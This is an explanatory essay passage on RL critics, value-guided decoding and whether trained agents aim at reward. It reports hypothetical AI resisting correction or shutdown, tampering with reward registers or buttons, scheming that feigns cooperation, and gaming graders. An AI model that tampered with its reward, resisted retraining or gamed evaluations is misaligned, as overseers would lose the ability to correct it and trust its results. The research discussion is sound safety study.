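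In language models, critics can have trouble estimating even small differences in value along the policy's own path. *TPPO* (2026) tested critics on mathematical reasoning with an 8-billion-parameter model, comparing their estimates at successive points in an answer with estimates obtained by sampling many completions. Standard PPO critics were right about whether the value had gone up or down only about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. A redesigned critic, which adds up a contribution from each token, improved on this by two to three percentage points.

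### Best-of-n sampling and value-guided decoding

Best-of-n sampling avoids scoring half-finished answers, because the reward model scores only complete ones. The policy generates all of these answers, so the method can only select from what the policy was already likely to write. Generating more answers raises the chance of getting a very good one, but also the chance that the reward model will overrate one.

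Value-guided decoding uses value estimates to choose tokens while a language model generates text. Liu and colleagues' method, PPO-MCTS, combines a PPO policy and its critic in a tree search similar to MuZero's. The policy proposes tokens, the critic evaluates the partial texts, and the search chooses the next token based on how often it visited each candidate. The search needs no learned world model. It includes PPO's penalty for departing from the original model, so it doesn't maximise the critic's estimate alone.

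They tested this on prompts that the model had to continue with a particular sentiment:

| Method | Positive when asked | Negative when asked |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Best of 50, chosen by the critic | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 91.1% |

Human judges also preferred the sentiment of the PPO-MCTS texts, by 49% to 27% for positive continuations and 47% to 29% for negative ones, but they more often rated the plain policy's texts as staying on topic. Training the policy for four times as many PPO steps achieved less than adding the search.

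Best-of-n did surprisingly badly here. If each sample had about a 52% chance of being positive, a set of 50 would almost always contain a positive one, so the critic must have been poor at picking out finished texts with the right sentiment. The tree search also had an advantage because its standard version scores a finished text with the actual reward instead of the critic's estimate.

Replacing the critic with the reward model throughout the search also gave worse results. The reward model was trained to score complete texts and wasn't adapted to how this policy would finish a partial one.

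The results also depended heavily on how the search used the critic. In a simpler method, the policy produced a shortlist of tokens and the critic's values alone determined the probability of choosing each one. On a chatbot task, this method earned an average reward of 0.89, compared with 1.72 for the plain policy and 1.75 for the full search. The failure resembles the collapse under breadth-first search, since in both cases the critic's estimates overrode the policy's preferences.

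PPO-MCTS is slower than ordinary generation, by a factor of about 2S if the policy and critic are the same size, where S is the number of simulations per token. With the 50 simulations used for sentiment, that factor is about 100, although reusing parts of the tree reduces the slowdown.

### Keeping the critic after training

A company that trains a model with PPO also ends up with a critic, which can influence the deployed system only if the company keeps it. Later work has used critics and similar value models in several ways, usually with smaller gains than in the sentiment test.

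Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTS-TTPO*, trained language models on maths problems with a variant of PPO and kept the critic to guide a search at test time. The critic is used to pick points in an answer where a fresh continuation seems most likely to help, the policy generates new endings from there, and the most common final answer is selected. On 902 problems, this method was right 66.5% of the time with 8 answers per problem and 67.9% with 128. Taking the most common answer from the same number of independent attempts gave 65.5% and 66.9%, so the critic added about one percentage point. In a related test, search raised the expected return by 0.025 when guided by the critic and by 0.119 when guided by true rewards. Inaccurate value estimates probably account for much of that difference.

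Developers can also train a value model after the policy is finished, which is useful if they used GRPO and have no critic to keep. In *KARL* (2026), which describes agents that search for information, the researchers collected answers from the finished policy and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict, from any partial answer, whether the attempt would succeed. At each step the policy writes two candidates and the value model picks one. Once the policy has made several complete attempts, the value model can also choose the best one or weight the votes for each final answer.

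A value model can help a policy already trained with PPO. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), search guided by a value model improved a PPO-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters more than majority voting did. But PPO had made the model's answers less varied. On two sets of competition maths problems, the original model was more likely than the PPO-trained one to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts. A search that gets its candidates from the policy can't find solutions that the policy no longer proposes.

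*DriveZero* (2026), a driving system from the carmaker Xiaomi, applies the same idea outside language. Xiaomi trained a driving policy with PPO in simulated traffic and kept the critic. At each decision, the system takes the policy's most likely action and samples up to 63 alternatives. As in model-predictive control, it simulates five steps for each action, using simple predictions of how other road users will move, and adds up the rewards and the critic's value for the final state. It chooses an alternative only if that alternative scores at least 0.03 higher than the policy's most likely action, because a smaller difference could be due to errors in the simulation or the critic.

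Consulting the critic before each action raised the average driving score from 93.01 to 93.57 out of 100 with the same weights. With only eight candidates, the gain was 0.11 points. The policy was already strong, and the safeguards against bad estimates also limit the critic's influence.

Xiaomi then trained a second policy to imitate the first using only camera images. This policy runs without the PPO critic but still compares options before acting. It proposes 64 trajectories, a separately trained network predicts how each would score on qualities such as safety, progress and comfort, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest total score.

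## Whether planning on predicted reward is the same as seeking reward

A planner maximises whatever its scoring function measures, and a learned scoring function may measure something other than the reward signal. MuZero may therefore not be seeking reward, even though it compares predicted rewards before every move. Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, and Alex Turner have argued about this at length, mostly over a single program.

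### The dispute over AlphaZero

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, plays Go, chess and shogi. It searches a tree of possible moves much as MuZero does, but it uses the game's rules instead of a learned model. Its reward depends only on the game's result, so the search uses the actual result when a line of play reaches the end of the game and a neural network's estimate when it doesn't.

Branwen argues that this system optimises only reward. With enough time, the search would follow every line to the end of the game, and real results would replace all the network's estimates. On this view the network is only a cache, which saves the program from repeating earlier searches, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes. If the network overrates capturing pieces, further search will find the captures that lose, and training will correct the network. Branwen also points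 out that such programs give up pieces or territory when ahead, to make the win safer, and take big risks when behind, because the search counts wins and losses but not margins.

Turner replies that training an evaluator on a reward signal and then searching with it doesn't make the whole system seek that signal. The evaluator might score highly anything that accompanied reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. Turner would call an agent reward-driven if it is effective and most of its optimisation comes from run-time search over an explicit reward. AlphaZero fails this test, in Turner's view, because most of its optimisation comes from the learned evaluator and it still played extremely well without search.

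They agree about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it because it is uncomputable, and Turner thinks even its computable variant would be a poor use of computing power. But AIXI has no learned evaluator whose scores could differ from the reward.

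Branwen and Turner therefore disagree about which facts determine what a system optimises. Branwen looks at where the system would end up with more search and training, and Turner looks at what determines its moves with the search it actually does. Suppose AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from a position and 40 of them reach the end of the game. The search averages over simulations, so real results get 5% of the weight and the network's estimates get 95%. A few moves before the end, the proportions might be reversed. By Turner's standard, the same program could become more reward-driven as the game goes on.

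Hamrick and colleagues removed the search from MuZero, which gives some evidence about how much run-time search contributes. Performance fell little on most tasks but a lot in Go. Branwen could answer that the policy network had learned from earlier searches, so its strength without search is still the product of search. A more direct test would leave AlphaZero's network unchanged and reverse the game results that the search uses, so that a loss counts as a win. The program would probably play to win until its search could reach the end of the game, and then play to lose. Giving it more search time would show how early in the game the reversed results could start to determine its moves.

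Branwen's argument is weaker for MuZero, which searches in a learned model. More search brings the plan closer to the best one according to that model, including its errors, and only further training on real experience can correct those errors.

The sacrifices that Branwen describes are good evidence that these programs don't simply collect pieces. But the sacrifices don't show whether a program aims to win or aims at the reward for winning, since it would make the same ones either way. Even a complete search wouldn't show which, because the "true reward" in AlphaZero's search is a rule applied to an imagined final position, and no move in Go can change that rule or the score in the computer's memory.

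### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge offers another way to divide these systems, in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each situation when it arises. An amortised optimiser learns a function from situations to responses, which is expensive to train but cheap to use, so the cost is spread over many uses. A reader suggested simpler mathematics for the distinction, which for rewards becomes:

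- Direct: a = argmaxₐ R̂(s, a)
- Amortised: a = f(s; φ), with the weights φ chosen during training

Here R̂ is the score for taking action a in situation s, and f is a neural network. With unlimited computing power, the direct optimiser finds the action with the highest score. The amortised optimiser matches the solutions in its training data as well as that data allows. Millidge concludes that a direct optimiser can behave arbitrarily differently from how it behaved before, whereas an amortised optimiser is likely to stay closer to what it learned.

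Millidge holds that only direct optimisers have reward as their target. A policy trained with PPO is amortised, because it repeats and generalises behaviour that led to reward in the past. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest reward estimate, but Millidge classes it as amortised too, because its network produces the estimates without working out what would happen next. Using a reward estimate at decision time therefore doesn't by itself make an agent a direct optimiser in this sense. Millidge links direct optimisation to model-based methods, but a deployed Dreamer agent is an exception.

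Most real planners, such as AlphaGo and EfficientZero, are hybrids that guide their search with learned networks. Millidge says people are hybrids too, acting on autopilot in familiar tasks and deliberating over new ones when they have the energy. Millidge is highly uncertain about advanced AI, but expects it to be a hybrid that relies mostly on amortisation, because amortisation saves so much computation.

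Readers of the post questioned how much safety the distinction provides. One argued that an amortised policy will learn the same unwanted solutions as a direct optimiser if they appear in its training data. Another worried that training could produce a network that performs direct optimisation internally. Millidge accepts that this is possible but thinks current architectures make it difficult.

A third reader gave RLHF as an example of amortised optimisation and best-of-n sampling as one of direct optimisation. But best-of-n maximises a reward model's score, which may differ from what people would reward. Millidge's claim about direct optimisers also requires that the score they maximise be the reward itself. When the score comes from a learned predictor, whether this is true depends on what the predictor learned to detect.

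### Two estimators and a reward register

Suppose a cleaning robot stores its reward in a memory register, and during training each piece of trash it cleared added 1 to the register. After training, engineers freeze the reward estimator, and the robot chooses the plan that the estimator scores highest. The robot can either clear five pieces of trash or set the register to 1,000.

| What the estimator learned to detect | Clear five pieces | Rewrite the register | The planner's choice |
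|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared trash | 5 | 0 | Clear the trash |
| The number in the register | 5 | 1,000 | Rewrite the register |

Both robots use the same planning algorithm, and both maximise predicted reward. Both estimators also fit the training data perfectly, provided that the robot never rewrote the register during training. The first robot's world model may even predict correctly that the register would read 1,000, but its estimator gives that fact no weight. (The second estimator's score of 1,000 assumes that it extrapolates well. A network that had never seen a reading above 10 might output something else.)

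The second robot tampers with its reward, but like any planner with a frozen estimator, it isn't fully a reward-seeker. If engineers moved the reward to a new register, the robot would keep rewriting the old one.

Branwen's point about correction has an awkward consequence if the first estimator isn't frozen. Suppose the robot rewrites the register by accident and gets a reward of 1,000 without clearing any trash. The estimator had predicted 0, so training will raise its score for rewriting the register. This makes the estimator better at predicting the reward signal, but it also steers the planner toward tampering.

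### Judging the future by the present reward function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. Dewey's alternative is an agent with a utility function that scores its whole history of observations and actions. The alignment researcher Abram Demski explains the difference by imagining that the utility calculation happens inside a box. An AIXI-like reinforcement learner predicts what the box will output, so it favours plans that modify the box to output more. Dewey's agent scores each possible future with the current box, so a plan gets no credit for modifying the box.

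The designers may not know the right utility function. In that case, Dewey's agent can consider several candidates and learn which is more probable. *Value learners & wireheading* describes the rule, which in symbols is:

a = argmaxₐ Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(U | h) U(h)

Here h is a possible history and U is a candidate utility function. The probability of each candidate depends on the history, so an agent with a badly designed learning rule could gain by producing evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. In one, the agent treats the user's preferences as fixed and learns about them by Bayesian inference. In the other, it works out what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a safe, fixed policy.

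Everitt and colleagues also give a precise version of Demski's box for agents that plan with a reward function. If Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function at time t and Sₜ for the state of the world, an ordinary agent choosing at time k maximises the first of these sums, and an agent that uses its current reward function maximises the second:

- Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Changing the settings later can raise the first sum directly. It can affect the second only by changing what the agent does afterwards, which is why one version of this agent avoids correction and keeps gathering rocks. Another version plans as if its current function will govern all its future actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the switches. It gathers diamonds once the user has corrected it, but it also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

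These results rely on assumptions that can fail. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can inspect the function, for example, the agent might persuade them to cooperate by changing it.

A fixed function can also receive false input. Everitt and colleagues describe a second grid, in which the agent sees only four squares and can attach fake pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A function that counts the diamonds in the image gives the faked image the highest possible score, even though the function is unchanged. Applying the function to the agent's beliefs about the world can solve the problem, but only if those beliefs distinguish real diamonds from pictures and the function interprets them correctly. The cleaning robot's first estimator has the same weakness. If it learned to recognise a clean floor in camera images, a photograph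 of a clean floor might also get a high estimate.

### Whether an agent could tell reward from what it stands for

Training data doesn't determine which estimator the cleaning robot ends up with. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) bases an argument about much more capable agents on a similar ambiguity. The paper's idealised agent learns its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion, so the agent has an incentive to intervene in how its reward is provided.

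The register example shows how little the agent needs to believe this. Suppose it assigns probability p to the hypothesis that the register is what counts, and 1 − p to the hypothesis that cleared trash is. Both fit all its experience, so training leaves p where it started. Clearing the trash is worth 5 on either hypothesis, while rewriting the register has an expected value of

p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 0

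This is more than 5 whenever p is above 0.5%. If the robot then tries it, the reward is 1,000, which supports the register hypothesis.

Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that humanity would likely not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would, under two assumptions, outcompete people for resources such as energy.

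Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible solutions and their concerns about each, including agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people, and agents that are averse to risk. A risk-averse robot might value each plan at the lowest reward predicted by any hypothesis it still finds plausible. Rewriting the register would then be worth 0 and clearing the trash 5, so it would clear the trash. This works only while the robot finds the trash hypothesis plausible, and it could stop doing so after a single accidental rewrite.

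Another reply is that the argument concerns an agent that holds both hypotheses and averages over them, whereas MuZero's reward predictor makes a single prediction for each imagined step. If the predictor has learned to detect cleared trash and ignores the register, the number in the register does not affect the plan, however large it is. How predictors generalise when the data fits both hypotheses is an empirical question.

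### Experiments with a frozen evaluator

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea of judging changes by present values into a training method, MCVL. The agent first learns a reward model and a Q-function from data that contains no reward hacking. Then, whenever the reward for a new experience differs noticeably from the prediction, MCVL trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It scores a test run of each copy with frozen versions of the current reward model and Q-function, adding up predicted rewards and a final value estimate as in model-predictive control. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience and the episode restarts. If each copy's estimated return is wrong by at most ε, MCVL rejects every experience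 that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε.

One of the seven test environments was a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch changed the reward for a rock from −1 to 10. Ordinary agents learned to exploit loopholes like this one, but agents with MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward across all seven environments (four grids and three simulated bodies). In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the frozen evaluator scored the copy that pushed rocks below the one that preferred diamonds, although pushing rocks would have earned more actual reward.

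Opryshko and colleagues also removed the check and trained agents on the rewards predicted by a frozen reward model. In five of the seven environments, these agents matched agents trained on the intended reward. Agents can thus maximise a reward estimate and still pass up available reward. In the other two environments, errors in the frozen model caused failures. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above any achievable return while real performance collapsed, so the agent was pursuing neither the task nor the reward.

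Whether MCVL avoided the hack depended on the evaluator's early training. In a grid where the agent moves a box, MCVL did no better than the ordinary agent when it had no hack-free training data. With 300 training steps on such data, all ten runs avoided the hack. The data came from a version of the grid without the loophole, so the evaluator couldn't have learned from it that the loophole was bad. Instead, the evaluator had learned to value moving the box before it encountered an easier source of reward.

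Opryshko and colleagues also tried checking the policy before and after each update. This didn't reliably prevent hacking, because by the time the agent's behaviour changed, its critic and reward model had already learned to rate the hack highly. Looking further ahead allowed the agent to evaluate the change with its old values, before they had adapted to it.

False input was also a problem for MCVL. In one grid, the agent waters tomatoes, and stepping on a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. MCVL prevented the hack only when the researchers supplied a model that kept track of the real tomatoes. The method also can't help when the evaluator has already learned to score the wrong thing highly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat in CoastRunners, whose reward model would score collecting points forever highly.

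The evaluator only determined what these agents could learn from. Unlike MuZero, they didn't plan by searching a world model. The experiments are therefore about how reward estimators generalise in small environments, and a more capable agent that understood its own reward mechanism might generalise differently.

### A critic that judges thoughts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a more capable agent that would understand its reward mechanism, a "brain-like AGI" modeled on a theory of the human brain. One part of the agent generates thoughts, which can be plans, memories or perceptions. A learned critic evaluates each thought as it occurs, and a fixed, innate part accepts or rejects the thought, largely based on those evaluations. When the agent receives an actual reward, the critic updates, roughly by crediting the thought that was active at that moment.

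In such an agent, predicting reward is separate from seeking it. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, knows that it would produce very intense feelings but finds the thought of taking it mostly neutral. People become addicted by using cocaine rather than reading about it, because the critic learns from experienced reward and very little from secondhand information. Similarly, the agent's world model could correctly predict that a plan would bring a large reward while its critic gave the plan a low score, and the agent would act on the critic's score. MuZero lacks this separation because its search adds predicted rewards directly to the score.

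Byrnes gives the example of an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on a wall. It would probably come to want the button pressed, and would seize control of the button if it could. It wouldn't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it understood the wiring. But if it did so once, its critic would update and it would want to do it again.

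One commenter found this too delicate, because an agent that is slightly too dumb would enjoy videos of the button and one that is slightly too smart would start to care about the wire. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would get no reward from the videos, so it would lose interest in them. Byrnes agreed that an agent can fall into the trap of tampering, but argued that whether it tries depends on its critic's estimates from before it has experienced tampering. The commenter thought that people's attachment to the real world comes from evolution rather than from learning within a lifetime, in which case an artificial agent might lack it.

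According to Byrnes, an agent that can think about its own reward will probably want more of it, other things being equal, and this weak drive is hard to avoid. A strong drive, to get reward no matter the consequences, is easier to avoid, because the critic only has to learn to value something else as well. But the critic must learn from reward to be useful, and Byrnes thinks that if it matched the reward function perfectly, the agent would tamper. Such an agent would be dangerous even before it tampered, because it could foresee that people would shut it down and repair the fault, which would give it a reason to take control of its surroundings first.

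Even an agent that never touches its reward mechanism could be dangerous. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025), Byrnes argues that almost every reward function in the research literature will eventually produce AI that pretends to be cooperative while looking for opportunities to behave very badly. For instance, an agent is penalized for lying only when someone detects the lie. Its critic could learn either that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad, because the training data fit both.

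## The argument that a trained policy does not aim at reward

A language model trained with PPO normally runs without a critic or a search, so it can aim at reward only if training has built that aim into the policy's own weights. Turner argued in 2022 that training usually doesn't do this. The argument is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO and rests on five premises:

1. Reward changes the policy's weights. It is not an input that the policy has to pursue.
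2. Each update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
3. Early in training, those computations concern the task, not reward.
4. An agent rarely tampers with its reward by accident, so training has few chances to strengthen tampering.
5. Once an agent has goals about the task, it will avoid experiences that would give it different ones.

Turner concludes that such an agent is unlikely to care mainly about reward, although it may well care about reward a little.

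### What an update can build

In PPO, reward affects only the weight updates, and the network that chooses the action never receives it as input. A language model can go through all of RLHF without a score ever appearing in its context. Textbooks that define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal therefore describe the purpose of the algorithm, and the resulting policy may have other goals or none. Carlsmith, who takes reward-seeking more seriously than Turner does, agrees that the structure of training isn't enough to tell whether a policy aims at reward.

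Some policies receive reward information. A Decision Transformer is a network whose input includes the return it should achieve, and a programming agent that runs the tests before submitting its work sees something close to its reward. A policy can also represent things that its input doesn't directly include. The first premise refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition, but it can't show that they won't arise.

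Turner has softened the second premise. The essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner changed this to say that reward makes certain actions more probable in certain situations, which allows for updates that create new computations. A reader had objected that GPT-3 presumably wasn't processing the meanings of words early in its training, so if training only strengthened existing computations, it was hard to see how GPT-3 ever started doing so.

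Turner replied with the example of an agent in a maze. Training reinforces the agent for moving right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there. To choose correctly, the network has to tell exits from walls, so the updates build features that distinguish them. A feature that represents the number in the reward register wouldn't help the agent choose a direction, so the updates wouldn't build one.

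The reply also implies that training would build a feature for reward when knowing about the task is not enough to pick the higher-scoring action and knowing about reward helps. Suppose a chatbot's grader scores long answers higher on medical questions and short answers higher on legal ones. Representing the grader's preferences would help the chatbot score well, but so would two separate habits of writing long medical answers and short legal ones.

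### Models that have read about reward

Turner defended the third premise with another example, in which an agent puts trash away in a room with blue walls. Nobody expects the agent to start by reasoning that putting trash away leads to seeing blue walls, and then end up pursuing blue walls. Turner asked why anyone should expect it to think about reward early on instead. Similarly, people value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

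In 2025 Turner withdrew this premise for language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on text about graders, reward and AIs that game their training. It can therefore produce a thought like "the grader probably checks the format" in its first episodes. If an answer that starts this way scores well, PPO makes the thought more probable, by the same process that strengthens a robot's habit of looking for trash. For such a model, the second premise counts against Turner's conclusion.

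The spread of such thoughts depends on how common they are at the start and how much they help. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in any trait of a model's answers follows an equation from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures the trait in one answer, T is the average of s over all answers, and ω is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose 10% of answers begin with a thought about the grader, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as probable. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.02, so the share rises to 12%. The trait's average can change even if the reward doesn't target the trait, but only if some answers already show it. In a small simulated policy, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait cannot change if no answer displays it.

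A trait that is merely rare faces a smaller obstacle. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a language model, uses a similar equation. In each batch, the log-odds of a behaviour rise by a learning constant times its advantage in reward over the alternatives. If that product is 0.005, a behaviour that starts in 1 answer in 10,000 reaches even odds after about 1,840 batches. One that starts in 1 answer in a million needs about 2,760, so a behaviour 100 times rarer takes only 1.5 times as long. A related equation, with the constant fitted on a single run, predicted how much each component of the reward would improve across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Those runs did not test whether thoughts about reward spread.

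The smooth equation also assumes that training samples the behaviour often enough for averages to be meaningful. A network that learns a video game from scratch may never produce anything like a thought about its grader, so Turner's third premise remains much more plausible for such a network.

Turner gives two further reasons why he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely. Language models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward, and may act on it once they see themselves as clever AIs. It also seems easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. Reinforcement learning would not have produced the goal by itself in either case.

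Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimiser in the strict sense, which includes trying to influence the reward signal. Turner also predicts that if a reward optimiser did appear, reinforcement learning alone would not be the cause. To refute this second prediction, the reward optimiser would also have to appear in a model trained without text about AI, persist after researchers removed the stereotypes about AI, or come with credible analysis tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

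Turner cites an Anthropic study of whether specification gaming can develop into reward tampering, in which Claude changed its own reward function in well under 1% of trials. That supports the prediction about tampering, but Turner acknowledges that it does not show how often models choose ordinary actions because those actions score well. Newer measurements of that tendency conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that versions of o3 from later in training sided more with the grader, but vigji (2026) could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*

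### Finding the button, and staying away from it

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in the can. The robot could press the button itself, but it may never try. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward if the agent keeps trying every action. A real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. Turner points out that if people met this condition, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

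This defends the fourth premise in the case of the button. But a reader of the essay objected that reward can diverge from the task even if the agent never discovers tampering. Almost any practical reward signal is imperfect, so ordinary work already includes actions that score better than the designers intended, such as hiding trash behind a curtain. A policy can learn to attend to what scores well without pressing the button.

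To support the last premise, Turner describes an agent that has learned to fetch raspberries for a reward of 1. Its next maze contains a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. If the agent foresees that getting the blueberry would retrain it to chase blueberries, and that it would then collect fewer raspberries, it stays out of the maze and so gets no blueberry reward that could change its policy.

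Another reader replied that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the reward of 100, and that a planner like EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, would pursue it. A third reader thought a planner might still prefer raspberries, because learned value estimates guide its search. Either can be right, depending on whether the planner scores futures by predicted reward or by what it already values.

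For a PPO policy, the premise requires the agent to understand how training works before it encounters the button, and Turner himself advises keeping the button out of reach until then. The agent must also be able to avoid the experience. It can leave a button alone, but it can't do its ordinary work without being scored on it. If it wants to keep its goals through such training, its best plan may be to score so well that the updates don't change them, which is how Carlsmith's schemers behave. It might also seize the button to stop people from retraining it. Turner's essay quotes a colleague who classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the robot's owners would still have reason to worry.

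### The argument from selection

The main counterargument starts from the higher scores a model can get by aiming at reward. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 essay introduced the phrase "training game", observed that people who rate an AI's work make systematic mistakes, so they sometimes prefer an answer that is not the most helpful or honest one. On those tasks, a model that works out what the raters will like earns more reward than one that only tries to help.

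Carlsmith adds that training can expose goals that are easy to separate from reward. If curiosity drives a model, developers can put it in situations where acting on curiosity scores badly, and the updates will weaken that drive. A model that understands the scoring and seeks reward on the current episode does well in all of these situations. The reader who raised GPT-3 likewise argued against Turner that when one policy scores better than another, we already have a strong reason to expect training to find the better one.

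Varied training could strengthen this advantage. Practice at sonnets reinforces the habits that produce good sonnets, but every task could reinforce a policy of finding out what scores well and doing it. Redwood Research gives this as one reason to expect a single goal that applies in all contexts. Turner's 2022 essay had already raised the possibility, but noted that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities.

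The post *Physics of RL* turns the idea into a toy mathematical model. It divides attempts at a task into two kinds: those where the agent reasons about reward and those where it relies on task-specific skills. Both kinds can eventually reach a perfect score. Each improves faster the more often the agent uses it, and progress in one environment partly carries over to others. With a single environment, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it starts with a higher score or improves fast enough to catch up.

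In the model, adding environments speeds up learning because practice in each one improves performance in the others. If reasoning about reward scores better on average than the specific skills and transfers at least as well, it prevails over them once there are enough environments, even if it was very rare at first. In simulations, each tenfold decrease in its initial frequency raised the required number of environments by a roughly constant factor.

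The conclusion depends on those two conditions, and neither has to hold. The toy model also assumes that getting better at the task doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward, an assumption its author calls unrealistic. One commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, though it isn't about reward. Another wanted the model to include a penalty for the extra skill, because reasoning about reward may add little if the agent still has to learn every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures spread a trait. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

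Even if selection favours caring about reward, it may not determine which kind of reward the model cares about. Carlsmith distinguishes a model that cares about the reward it will actually receive from one that cares about the reward it would receive if developers picked the episode for training. The first model might try to get its episode picked for training. A model could also care about what a hypothetical panel of evaluators would think, which gives it no obvious reason to interfere with the real evaluators.

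### When reward's correlates are no longer enough

Turner replies that training that selects for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching goals and reaching red things. The agent's scores are therefore no reason to conclude that it aims at reward rather than at one of the others. Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known example in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right.

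Training can produce a policy that follows an imperfect correlate of reward, even when another policy would earn more. Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with a hint, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When half the hints are right, always following them earns about half the available reward, whereas doing the arithmetic correctly would earn all of it. The fact that a policy would earn high reward is therefore a reason to expect it only if training can reach it from where the model starts.

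Turner's reply is weaker when no single correlate works across all of training. Suppose the office robot trains under three scoring systems, each with a maximum of 10:

| Policy | Sensor in the bin | Camera that checks the floor | Inspector who rewards speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bins the trash | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7.7 |
| Always hides the trash | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Has a separate habit for each system | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
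| Works out what the system measures | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When only the bin sensor is used for scoring, the robot that bins trash scores as well as the reward-seeker, which studies how it is scored. When all three systems are used together, the robot that bins trash scores lower than the reward-seeker, and so does the robot that hides trash. But a robot with a bundle of habits still scores as well as the reward-seeker. Redwood Research calls such a bundle a kludge and lists it, along with fitness-seeking and scheming, among the kinds of motivation that could score close to the maximum.

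Only a new scoring system can break the tie. When a fourth one arrives, the robot with separate habits has to learn another habit, while the robot that works out what the system measures may score well at once. It regains this advantage with each new system. Turner's reply should therefore fail when the reward signals are imperfect in many different ways and change faster than the policy can form habits, and the policy can already reason about them with little computation. Training a language model on thousands of separately built tasks, each with its own grader, comes much closer to these conditions than training a robot on one task.

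With more accurate scoring, the robot that bins trash would again tie with a reward-seeker, because doing the task would earn full marks everywhere. Developers can also change what counts as doing the task. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable, so a model that just follows instructions can score as well as a reward-seeker. Redwood Research notes that this helps well-aligned motivations compete.

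Turner also objects that the same selection argument would predict that people care mainly about passing on their genes, since evolution selected them for it, and they don't. But early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have given them a desire for it. Language models do have a concept of reward, which is the fact that led Turner to withdraw the third premise, and this weakens the comparison with evolution.

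### Pressing the button in imagination

The premise that agents rarely stumble on tampering may not hold for Dreamer, whose policy learns mainly from imagined actions. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing its own reward button at each decision. On average, it would press the button 0.1 times in 100,000 real decisions and 100 times in 100 million imagined ones. This example assumes 1,000 imagined decisions for each real one, and DreamerV2's ratio on Atari is ten times as high.

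The conclusions drawn from these numbers are based on reasoning about the algorithms, not on an experiment. The Doom controller and the humanoid robot described earlier learned to exploit errors in their world models, but neither had a reward button.

A PPO robot would learn very little from a single real press. If clipping limits the change in the probability of pressing to about 20% per update, one press raises that probability from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million. Assuming one press per update and no other influences, the robot would need roughly 6 million decisions before pressing became common. Dreamer, by contrast, stores a real press, trains its world model on it repeatedly and can start imagined rollouts from the moments just before it.

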